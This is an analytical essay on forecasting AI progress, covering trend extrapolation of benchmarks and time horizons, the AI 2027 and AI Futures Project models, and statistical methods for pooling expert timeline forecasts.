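Time horizons grow multiplicatively, so forecasters plot them on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line. Benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate because they cannot exceed 100%. Todd says that scores grow multiplicatively at the low end, which fits a rise from 2% to 4%, but a score of 60% cannot double.

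Converting scores to odds solves this problem. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, from 0.0204 to 0.0417, while going from 40% to 42% raises them by 9%, from 0.667 to 0.724. Both are gains of two percentage points, but the first is more than eight times as large on a log-odds scale. Gains near the ceiling are large again, since going from 96% to 98% also roughly doubles the odds.

The scale on which a trend is extended greatly changes the forecast. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months and the trend continues for three more years. If the score keeps gaining two percentage points every six months, it reaches 16%. If it keeps doubling, it reaches an impossible 256%. If the odds keep growing at the same rate, it reaches 75%.

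There is a theoretical reason to prefer odds. In the standard statistical model of test results, which Epoch AI uses to put mathematics benchmarks on a common scale, the log odds that an AI system solves a question are

a(θ − b),

where θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. If ability rises steadily, the log odds on every question rise steadily too. A benchmark's overall score mixes questions of different difficulty, so it follows this pattern only roughly.

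On FrontierMath, the accuracy of a trend line depended on its starting point as well as its scale. The best score rose from 2% in late November 2024 to 41% at the end of 2025. Extending that trend to September 2026 gives just under 70% in percentage points and nearly 90% in odds. The actual score was 94%, helped somewhat by the repairs to the benchmark in June. But a forecaster who started the line after o3's announcement, at 24%, would have got only about 55% from the odds method, and nobody could have known at the time which starting point would work better.

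### Did progress speed up after 2024?

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI compared curves in a test much like a small forecasting competition. It took four measures of AI ability and fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a set date. It scored each curve on the later data, mainly over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

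Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: METR's time horizon on a log scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Across these three, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, an index of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

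Several continuously accelerating curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on an exact rate. Long-range forecasts would differ greatly depending on whether progress sped up once and then held steady or keeps accelerating. The three measures also come mainly from programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results.

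The test also benefits from hindsight, because Epoch's researchers put the pair of lines on their list in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had changed the trend. The test is good evidence about which line to extend now, but it does not show that anyone could have picked that line in the summer of 2024.

### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report was the most influential early attempt to model the causes of AI progress. It estimated in four steps when AI would be able to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

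1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Cotra based her estimates on biology, for example on how much computation a human brain performs while growing up, or all animal brains performed over the course of evolution.
2. Reduce that requirement year by year, because better algorithms get the same result from less computation.
3. Project how fast computation will become cheaper and how much more companies will spend on it.
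4. Find the year in which the largest affordable training run meets the requirement.

Her median was about 2050. In the second step, she assumed better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, somewhat slower than the 16-month halving time two OpenAI researchers had measured for image recognition. Later estimates for language models are closer to eight months. Over ten years, halving every eight months cuts the requirement about 33,000-fold, compared with 16-fold for halving every two and a half years.

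One view among readers of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, is that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress alone ruined the forecast, since her other inputs were more or less right. She had only one study of algorithmic progress available, and on this view the date would have been far too late even if she had rounded the study's figure up instead of down. Another reader doubted this, because in 2022, when Cotra moved her forecast to an earlier date, she changed about five things, and none of them was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. The model could therefore have produced an earlier date in 2020 as well, and what sounded reasonable may have influenced the choice of inputs.

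Both accounts weaken the case for detailed models. Either a single wrong input can move the answer by decades, or a model with many inputs lets its builder reach a date that seemed plausible from the start.

### AI 2027 and the curve that accelerates

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but their medians were somewhat later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested that readers treat the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile of how fast things might go.

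One of the models behind the scenario extended METR's time horizon until AI could match the best human programmers. It gave a large share of its probability to a curve that grows faster than exponentially, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, then n doublings take

D(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10D(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

This total cannot exceed 10D, so if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite within 45 months.

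In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of the model. The main complaint was that the accelerating curve largely determined the dates but had little support in METR's data or in theory. Titotal also pointed out that the starting horizon hardly mattered. Under the model's formula, going from a horizon of 15 minutes to one working month (167 hours) takes 28 months on the accelerating curve. If today's systems could manage only 15 seconds, a 60th as much, it would take 36 months. On a steady exponential with the same first doubling time, the two answers would be 42 and 69 months. The model's dates therefore depend mostly on its builders' assumption about the curve.

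Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model, which moved its dates somewhat later. He still considered the accelerating curve a serious possibility, because an AI system that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd argues more concretely that a system that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should need little more to do so over several months.

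On the data available in 2025, titotal was right. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Horizons have since grown faster, but Epoch's results suggest that a single change in the growth rate explains this at least as well as such a curve.

The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has moved away from this method. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed two "huge weaknesses" of using time horizons: nobody knows what horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how much the curve should accelerate.

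### How AI 2027 has fared

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It raised the estimate to about 75% in July and to 70–90%, the range Todd cites, in August. The estimate depends heavily on the averaging method. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

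The categories also differ widely. A writer on the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the speed-up AI gave programmers was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. The reply was that revenue, arguably a better sign of usefulness, had since overtaken the scenario. The AI Futures Project says it was most wrong about the rise in public concern over AI. It also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened.

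A pace of 70–90% is impressive for a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction. But the grading doesn't compare the scenario's accuracy with that of a plain trend line drawn in April 2025 for the same quantities. It also doesn't test the accelerating curve, because that curve stays close to a steady one for the first year or so.

### From inputs to a date

The AI Futures Project replaced its first model at the end of 2025. The new model's forecasts include the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland and colleagues published a version with only three inputs, which makes the logic easy to follow.

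The first input is how much AI speeds up programmers now. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2, meaning they work twice as fast. The second is how long the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) takes to double, which he put at five months. The third is the speed-up that an Automated Coder would give, which he put at 20. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast is May 2028. The table shows how the date moves when one input changes.

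| Input changed | Date |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up of 1.2, the top of the range METR measured | May 2029 |
| Present speed-up of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs a speed-up of 32 | September 2028 |

The required speed-up hardly matters, although it sounds like the most speculative input, because raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than one doubling. The available estimates of the present speed-up move the date by 20 months, even though it should be the easiest input to measure. METR thought its own range was too low, since programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. The Anthropic staff probably overestimate the speed-up.

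The full model adds feedback. As AI does more of the research, progress speeds up, which brings the next stage of automation sooner. Growth in computing power and research staff can also change. The forecasters give each input a range of values, run the model many times, and count how often the milestone arrives by each date.

The AI Futures Project also sets the level of ability that counts as an Automated Coder in three ways, using time horizons, coding speed-up and company revenue, and then combines the three results with weights. The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and the methods share the rest of the model. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously leaned towards its existing views.

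Even the model's builders disagree about when the Automated Coder will arrive. After personal adjustments, their August medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 in April, partly because of a new judgment that an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one year, not three.

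### The surprise of November 2026

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the gain to AI assistance. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

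In response, Lifland and colleagues compared the full model with several simple extrapolations. They forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive, which is the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
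| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the contributors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI progress. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. The model behind *AI 2027* had predicted a comparable coding milestone in December 2028, and Lifland had pushed his own forecast to 2030 to allow for errors in the model. In August he thought 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later he was among those expecting the more advanced milestone in 2027.

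The new forecasts rest on one uncertain measurement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. The last row of the table deserves particular caution because it keeps only the runs that match a result to which the model gave a very low probability. These are the model's most extreme runs, and nobody knows whether they forecast the following year accurately.

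Unlike a trend line, a detailed model can separate the causes of a speed-up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He considers METR's report strong evidence on the first link but weak evidence on the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold research back later. He therefore moved a long way towards expecting automation soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

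Some critics think both approaches exaggerate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated 80% time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long, and the horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times too long. METR's own explanations support this criticism, since its tasks are self-contained and easy to score, while most real work depends on knowing the project and the people. A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecasts, by about 15 months at the post-2024 doubling time or 2.7 years at the old one. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would be a more serious problem.

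### A pool with both trends

Unlike the entrants in M5, people who model AI progress have very few series to learn from. METR's revised trend since 2023 rests on 11 record-setting AI models, and Epoch had only four measures, three of which show much the same trend. That is too little data to support a forecasting model with a dozen uncertain inputs, and the record of such models supports this conclusion. *AI 2027* forecast faster progress than occurred, biological anchors forecast much slower progress, and the model of August 2026 failed its first hard test within three months.

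Simple methods have the opposite weakness. A trend line contains no information about causes, so it can't be used to predict a change in the trend, and recent changes have produced the largest errors. The old seven-month doubling time fit the data well in March 2025 but forecast 2026 poorly. A model of causes could in principle have included the developments behind the jump from reasoning models and the speed-up at Anthropic, though the actual models gave them too little weight.

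A pool can therefore usefully contain both a steady trend and an accelerating one. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 131 days at first. On the steady trend, it grows 6.9-fold in one year, 48-fold in two and about 330-fold in three. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it grows 8.6-fold in one year, 213-fold in two and about 150,000-fold in three. After a year the two forecasts differ by a quarter, much less than the uncertainty in METR's measurements, so forecasters will have to choose between the forecasts or weight them before the data can distinguish them.

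The two trends are mutually exclusive scenarios, so the forecaster should average the probabilities they imply, not draw a third curve between them. Suppose a milestone needs 150-fold growth within two years. Only the accelerating trend reaches it, so with equal weights, and ignoring other uncertainty, the probability is 50%. A curve halfway between the two on a log scale would reach only about 100-fold growth, so a forecaster relying on it would expect the milestone to be missed. Todd made a version of this mistake when he forecast points halfway between the old trend and the new one.

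The pool should also include a slower trend, since the AI Futures Project itself expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Most of the extrapolations that Lifland and colleagues ran in November rely on the same recent evidence from Anthropic, so the pool should count them as one forecast of accelerating progress.

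## How should forecasts of when something will happen be combined?

A forecast of when AI will reach a milestone gives the probability that it will have done so by each year. A forecaster might give a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2060. Connecting those points produces a curve that forecasters call a timeline, though they often quote only its median, the year in which it passes 50%. An analyst can average several timelines in two ways, and the results can differ by decades.

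### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

For each year, the linear pool averages the probabilities that forecasters give for the event happening by then. For each probability, quantile averaging takes the mean of the years in which forecasters reach it. On a graph of cumulative probability with years along the bottom, the linear pool averages the forecasters' curves vertically, and quantile averaging averages them horizontally.

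Suppose one expert expects a milestone around 2030, with a standard deviation of 2 years, and another expects it around 2060, with a standard deviation of 10 years. If both forecasts are normal distributions, the first expert gives a 99.4% probability that the milestone will happen by 2035, and the second gives 0.6%. The linear pool gives 50%.

Wang and colleagues explain that averaging the quantiles of normal distributions produces another normal distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of the originals. Here the mean is 2045 and the standard deviation is 6 years. The year 2035 is 1.67 standard deviations before the mean, so the combined probability of the event happening by 2035 is about 5%.

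| | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2035 | 50% | 5% |
| Probability by 2045 | 53% | 50% |
| Probability by 2055 | 65% | 95% |
| Median | 2035 | 2045 |
| 10th to 90th percentile | 2028 to 2068 | 2037 to 2053 |

Both pooled timelines have a mean of 2045, but quantile averaging puts 82% probability on the years from 2037 to 2053. The first expert considers those years practically impossible and the second gives them 23%, so quantile averaging assigns a high probability to a period that both experts consider unlikely.

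Another weakness of the linear pool is that its median can be very sensitive to the weights. In this example, almost all of its early probability comes from one expert and almost all of its late probability from the other, so the median falls in the gap between them. Lowering the first expert's weight from 55% to 45% moves the median from 2033 to 2047, but lowers the probability of the event by 2035 only from 55% to 45%. Reporting a pooled timeline as probabilities for several years is therefore safer than reporting a median.

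### Is disagreement noise or information?

Quantile averaging makes sense if all the forecasters are estimating the same underlying timeline and each misses it by a random amount, because averaging their dates then cancels much of the error. In that case, there is no reason for the pooled timeline to be wider than a typical forecaster's.

The linear pool makes sense if the forecasters have competing views of how the world works and nobody knows which is right. The first expert may think current methods are enough, while the second thinks AI needs another major discovery. The event will then probably happen near 2030 or near 2060 rather than halfway between, so an analyst should average the experts' probabilities, as with other mutually exclusive scenarios.

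Evidence from economics favours averaging quantiles, which for forecasts of timing means averaging dates. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) compared the two methods on growth and inflation forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaging quantiles was more accurate both when the linear pool, which averages probabilities, was overconfident and when it was underconfident. A linear pool of well-calibrated forecasters tends to be too wide, because each forecast already allows for error and the pool adds the forecasters' disagreement on top. The extra width helps if the individual forecasters are overconfident.

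Experts who assess risks are often overconfident. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, tested quantile averaging on 49 studies of expert judgment and found that it gave the narrowest ranges and lost accuracy. In 28 of the 49 studies, a statistical test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis that the averaged quantiles were accurate. If they had always been accurate, about two or three rejections would be expected by chance.

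The two findings are consistent. Economists who forecast next year's inflation start from the same recent figures and have had decades of feedback, so much of their disagreement is probably noise. People who forecast the arrival of very capable AI have no such feedback and disagree about causes, and benchmark results have often fallen outside the ranges they gave. The linear pool is therefore the better default for AI timelines. Averaging the forecasters' quantiles, or taking their median, is reasonable for next year's score on a benchmark, because everyone is extending the same record.

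### How much of the spread is disagreement?

The choice between linear pooling and quantile averaging matters most when disagreement accounts for much of the linear pool's variance. That variance is the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the variance of their means. In the two-expert example, the experts' variances average (4 + 100)/2 = 52, and the variance of their means is 15² = 225. Disagreement therefore accounts for 81% of the pool's variance, and quantile averaging leaves all of it out.

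Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, measured this split for forecasts of the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, as well as AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public. For some questions they asked for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, fitted a distribution to each person's answers and divided the total variance into its parts. The table gives the economists' results beside the average for the first three rounds of LEAP.

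| Forecast | Each expert's own uncertainty | Disagreement between experts |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 84% | 16% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 80% | 20% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 88% | 12% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 60% | 40% |
| LEAP questions on AI | 49% | 51% |

Economists mostly agree about growth in 2030, and the two pooling methods give similar ranges. The median of the economists' 10th percentiles was 1.0% a year, and the median of their 90th percentiles was 4.0%. The linear pool of the same forecasts ran from 0.73% to 4.56%. Karger and colleagues use the medians as their main results because they expect medians to be more accurate, and use the linear pool to show how much people disagree.

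On a typical LEAP question, quantile averaging would discard about half of the linear pool's variance. If the experts' distributions are roughly normal, the resulting range would be at least 30% narrower than the linear pool's.

Karger and colleagues asked economists for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, to separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what a given amount of progress would do to the economy. For growth in 2030, disagreement about the speed of progress accounted for 0.3% of the total variance, and disagreement about its economic effects accounted for 16.1%. Some of that 16.1% may really reflect disagreement about AI progress, because two economists who both imagined "rapid" progress could have pictured different AI systems. The split also omits 11% to 21% of the economists, depending on the question, because the distributions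 fitted to their answers contradicted one another. Even so, two economists with the same AI timeline can evidently expect very different growth, so a GDP forecast is not a reliable guide to the forecaster's AI timeline.

### How a survey of 2,778 researchers becomes one curve

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the best-known source of pooled timelines. It ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The organisers turned their answers into a timeline in three steps.

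1. Each respondent gave three points on a curve. Half of them named the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within three set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.
2. The organisers fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts at zero and has a long tail to the right, to each respondent's points.
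3. For each year, they took the mean of the probabilities on all the fitted curves. This is a linear pool.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski (2024) checked how much each step affects the result. In the second step, replacing the gamma distributions with curves that match every point exactly hardly moved the pooled timeline, even though the gamma distributions can fit individual answers badly. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by several hundred.

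The pooling step matters much more. Averaging the dates was unworkable because a few people typed enormous numbers. The median answer for when there would be a 10% chance that machines could do every occupation was 40 years, but the mean was about 508,000 years. The geometric mean of odds also failed, because many of the curves reach 0% or 100% and a single such value determines the result.

Adamczewski chose the median, which gives the same curve whether it is taken over the probabilities for each year or over the years for each probability. This is because at least half of the curves pass above a given point exactly when at least half of the forecasters reach that probability by that year. The median curve starts lower than the mean curve and later overtakes it. If 40% of researchers are certain of a milestone by 2060 and the other 60% rule it out, the mean is 40% and the median is 0%.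 If the shares are reversed, the mean is 60% and the median is 100%. The real answers came close to this pattern for the automation of every occupation by 2080 or 2100, with one large group of researchers giving probabilities near 0% and another near 100%.

Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". When opinions split into two camps, the mean is probably the better choice, because it changes gradually as people move from one camp to the other, while the median can jump from near zero to near certainty.

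### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The survey's pooled median forecast differed by 69 years depending on the wording of the question. The organisers asked some respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the pooled median was 2047. They asked others when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the pooled median was 2116.

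An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The probability that machines can do every occupation by a given year should therefore be at least as high as the probability that they can do every task, but respondents gave a lower probability for occupations. Part of the gap may come from the text around the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the question about occupations followed several about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon.

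The answers also depended on whether people were asked for a date or a probability. The table shows the median answer for each group.

| Milestone | Asked for a date | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% chance within 20 years | 50% chance within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 50% chance within 70 years | 10% chance within 50 years |

Pooling answers from more researchers would not fix this, because the wording shifts the answers of everybody who reads the same question. The organisers reduced the shift by pooling across the two forms of question, date and probability. They did not pool across tasks and occupations. Adamczewski argues that they should have, because people then quote whichever figure suits them. Of the first 20 articles he found that cited the survey, seven reported at least one of the two results, and six of those gave only the figure for tasks. Karger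 and colleagues also mention only the figure for tasks, 2047.

Adamczewski gives tasks and occupations equal weight and takes the median of the individual curves, which yields a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. These dates are a compromise between contradictory answers, so 2073 is not very reliable as a forecast. The spread of answers is more informative. For 2048, a quarter of the experts gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 60% or more. The answers also date from 2023, before reasoning models.

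### Ten published timelines

In January 2023 Epoch AI combined ten published timelines, using one rule for the five that came from explicit models and another for the five that were judgments. The models included biological anchors, Cotra's estimate based on the computation used by brains and evolution. The judgments came from forecasting groups, AI researchers and individuals who had weighed everything they knew. Eight staff members weighted each timeline by how much they trusted it, and Epoch averaged their weights.

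Epoch combined the models with a linear pool, treating each model's weight as the chance that its assumptions are right. It combined the forecasters' judgments with the geometric mean of odds, since each forecaster had already allowed for several possibilities.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| Judgments | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

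Most of the 44-year gap between the medians comes from differences between the forecasts rather than between the pooling rules. A weighted mean of the five judgments' probabilities for 2050 is also 57%. For the models, the geometric mean of odds would give about 24% by 2050, and the weighted mean of the published probabilities would give about 29%.

Averaging the models' dates would have been a mistake. One model estimated what share of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made, and its median was later than the year 3000. It had only 3% of the weight, but moving its median from 2100 to 3000 would make the average date 27 years later. By contrast, it can change the linear pool's probability for any year by at most three percentage points.

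The linear pool does not suit all five models perfectly. One of them estimates when scientists will be able to simulate a whole human brain, which is a second route to the same outcome rather than a rival account of the first. The arrival date depends on whichever route succeeds sooner, so averaging the two forecasts understates the chance of arrival by a given year. Biological anchors gave 47% by 2050 and brain simulation gave 25%. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or about 60%, compared with an average of 36%. The error is small here because Epoch's staff gave brain simulation a weight of only 3%, partly because its projections had not held up, but it would not be small with larger weights.

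The weights were also subjective. One staff member gave biological anchors 14% of the weight among the models, and another gave it 83%. Epoch warned readers to take the pooled figures "with a large pinch of salt".

The judgment given the most weight came from the forecasting group Samotsvety. For Epoch's review, Atkinson recombined the members' individual timelines by fitting a gamma distribution to each and taking the geometric mean of the odds for every year. The table compares the result with the group's own averages in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*.

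| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's mean answers | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2041 | 2164 |
| Group's geometric mean of odds | 30% | 63% | 82% | | |
| Atkinson's re-pooling | 28% | 59% | 89% | 2043 | 2104 |

The group's two rows are almost the same, so the pooling rule made almost no difference to its probabilities. Atkinson used the same geometric mean of odds but got 89% by 2100 instead of 82%, which suggests the fitted curves caused the change. Some members put their 90% date at 2200 or 2250, and a gamma distribution that fits someone's probabilities for the next few decades can miss such a long tail. Fitting had little effect on the researchers' survey, with its thousands of answers, but it matters more for a small group, especially far from the median. An analyst should check that each fitted curve still gives roughly the probabilities the forecaster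 stated.

### When the event may never happen

A timeline also has to include the chance that the event never happens. In the spring 2026 round of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and then when this would happen, assuming it does. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

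The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI this century. If it arrives, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these probabilities by 0.8 accounts for the 20% chance of no AGI this century, and lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to 40%.

| Year | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

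The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional probabilities for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% probability, and their conditional median was 2047, so their overall probability by 2047 is 40%.

These products are approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate sets of answers and may come from different people. Suppose three experts think the probability of AGI before 2100 is 99%, 80% and 40%. If it does arrive by then, they think the probability that it arrives by 2050 is 80%, 50% and 10%, respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%.

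- If the most confident expert also expects the earliest date, and so on down, the experts' overall probabilities are 79%, 40% and 4%. The median is 40%.
- If the expert who is surest that AGI will come expects it latest, and the most doubtful expects it earliest, the overall probabilities are 10%, 40% and 32%. The median is 32%.

The institute has each panellist's pair of answers, so it could avoid the problem by multiplying them first and pooling the products afterwards.

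### Forecasts of different things

Pooling assumes that all the forecasts are about the same event, but forecasts of AI timelines often are not. Epoch AI cautioned that its ten sources defined their milestone differently. Samotsvety forecast a system that could pass as human in a demanding conversation with a top-5% human who can consult experts, while one of the models forecast brain simulation. The Forecasting Research Institute's post on its spring 2026 results gives two definitions of AGI. The main text sets the bar at the 90th percentile of professionals and limits cost, while a footnote sets it at top human performance and does not mention cost.

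Averaging forecasts that define the event differently doesn't produce a forecast of any one event. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, while LEAP's experts had forecast AGI for the late 2050s. The midpoint, around 2042, doesn't predict when either event will happen. Some of the gap comes from real disagreement and some from the difference between doing AI research and doing every desk job, and the average doesn't show how much comes from each.

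An analyst who needs one timeline can pick a single event and convert forecasts of other events into forecasts of that one. Suppose a group expects AI to automate coding in 2029, with a standard deviation of 2 years, and the analyst thinks AI will take another 6 years to match professionals in every desk job, with a standard deviation of 3. If the delay does not depend on the starting date, the means add and so do the variances. The converted forecast is 2035, with a standard deviation of √(4 + 9), or about 3.6 years. The delay is a guess, but stating it lets other people dispute it. When reaching the harder milestone implies having reached the easier one, the analyst can also check that the harder one is never forecast as more likely by the same date.

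If two differently worded questions should have the same answer, as with those about tasks and occupations, the gap between their forecasts is error, so it makes sense to pool the forecasts.

Even the people who write a survey sometimes misreport what they asked. In its original November 2025 report on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that the 23% is a forecast of a vote share, not of the chance of rapid progress.

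The difference can be large. Adapting one of titotal's examples, suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. The vote share she expects is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

Her best answer depends on the scoring rule and differs from her probability of rapid progress. The organisers scored squared errors, so she should answer 36%. If they had scored absolute errors, she should answer 20%, the most likely result.

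The institute corrected the wording after titotal and another critic raised the problem. In the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". We still can't be sure what respondents meant, because the question ran to more than three pages and at least one superforecaster admitted answering a different one. It is therefore unsafe to pool the 23% with anyone's probability of rapid progress. The institute replied that the error did not affect the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report.

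People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, so the organisers asked about the panel's votes, which anyone can count, to be able to score the forecasts. Titotal suggests asking two questions, one directly about the chance of rapid progress, to learn what the experts believe, and one about the panel's vote, to test how well they forecast. Karger and colleagues also asked respondents which scenario a panel of experts would choose, and they report the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. Their average of 14% for rapid progress among economists may therefore contain some of the same confusion.

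## Should a pooled AI forecast be shifted to correct past underestimation?

Most scored forecasts of AI benchmarks and revenue since 2021 have been too low, and averaging forecasts doesn't remove an error they share. An analyst could measure how far past forecasts fell short and raise the next one to match. Weather forecasters routinely make such corrections, which sometimes improve economic forecasts too. On the AI Digest's 2025 survey, however, a uniform correction would have made more forecasts worse than better. The case for a correction is strongest for AI companies' revenue.

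### Why better averaging is not enough

No choice of weights removes an error that all the forecasts share. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) demonstrates this with forecasts by European electricity grid operators. It also tests a correction that multiplies the operator's forecast by a fixed ratio for each hour of the day, learned from earlier data. In Italy this cut the squared error by 82%, more than any weighting did. In Hungary and Denmark, where the ratio was small or drifted, it increased the error by 33% and 66%.

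Adding different kinds of forecaster can also reduce a shared error, but AI forecasters may share that error. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested AI models on whether and when scientific advances would happen. Most models leaned towards "no", though GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 leaned towards "yes". The models also tended to predict that advances would happen later than they did.

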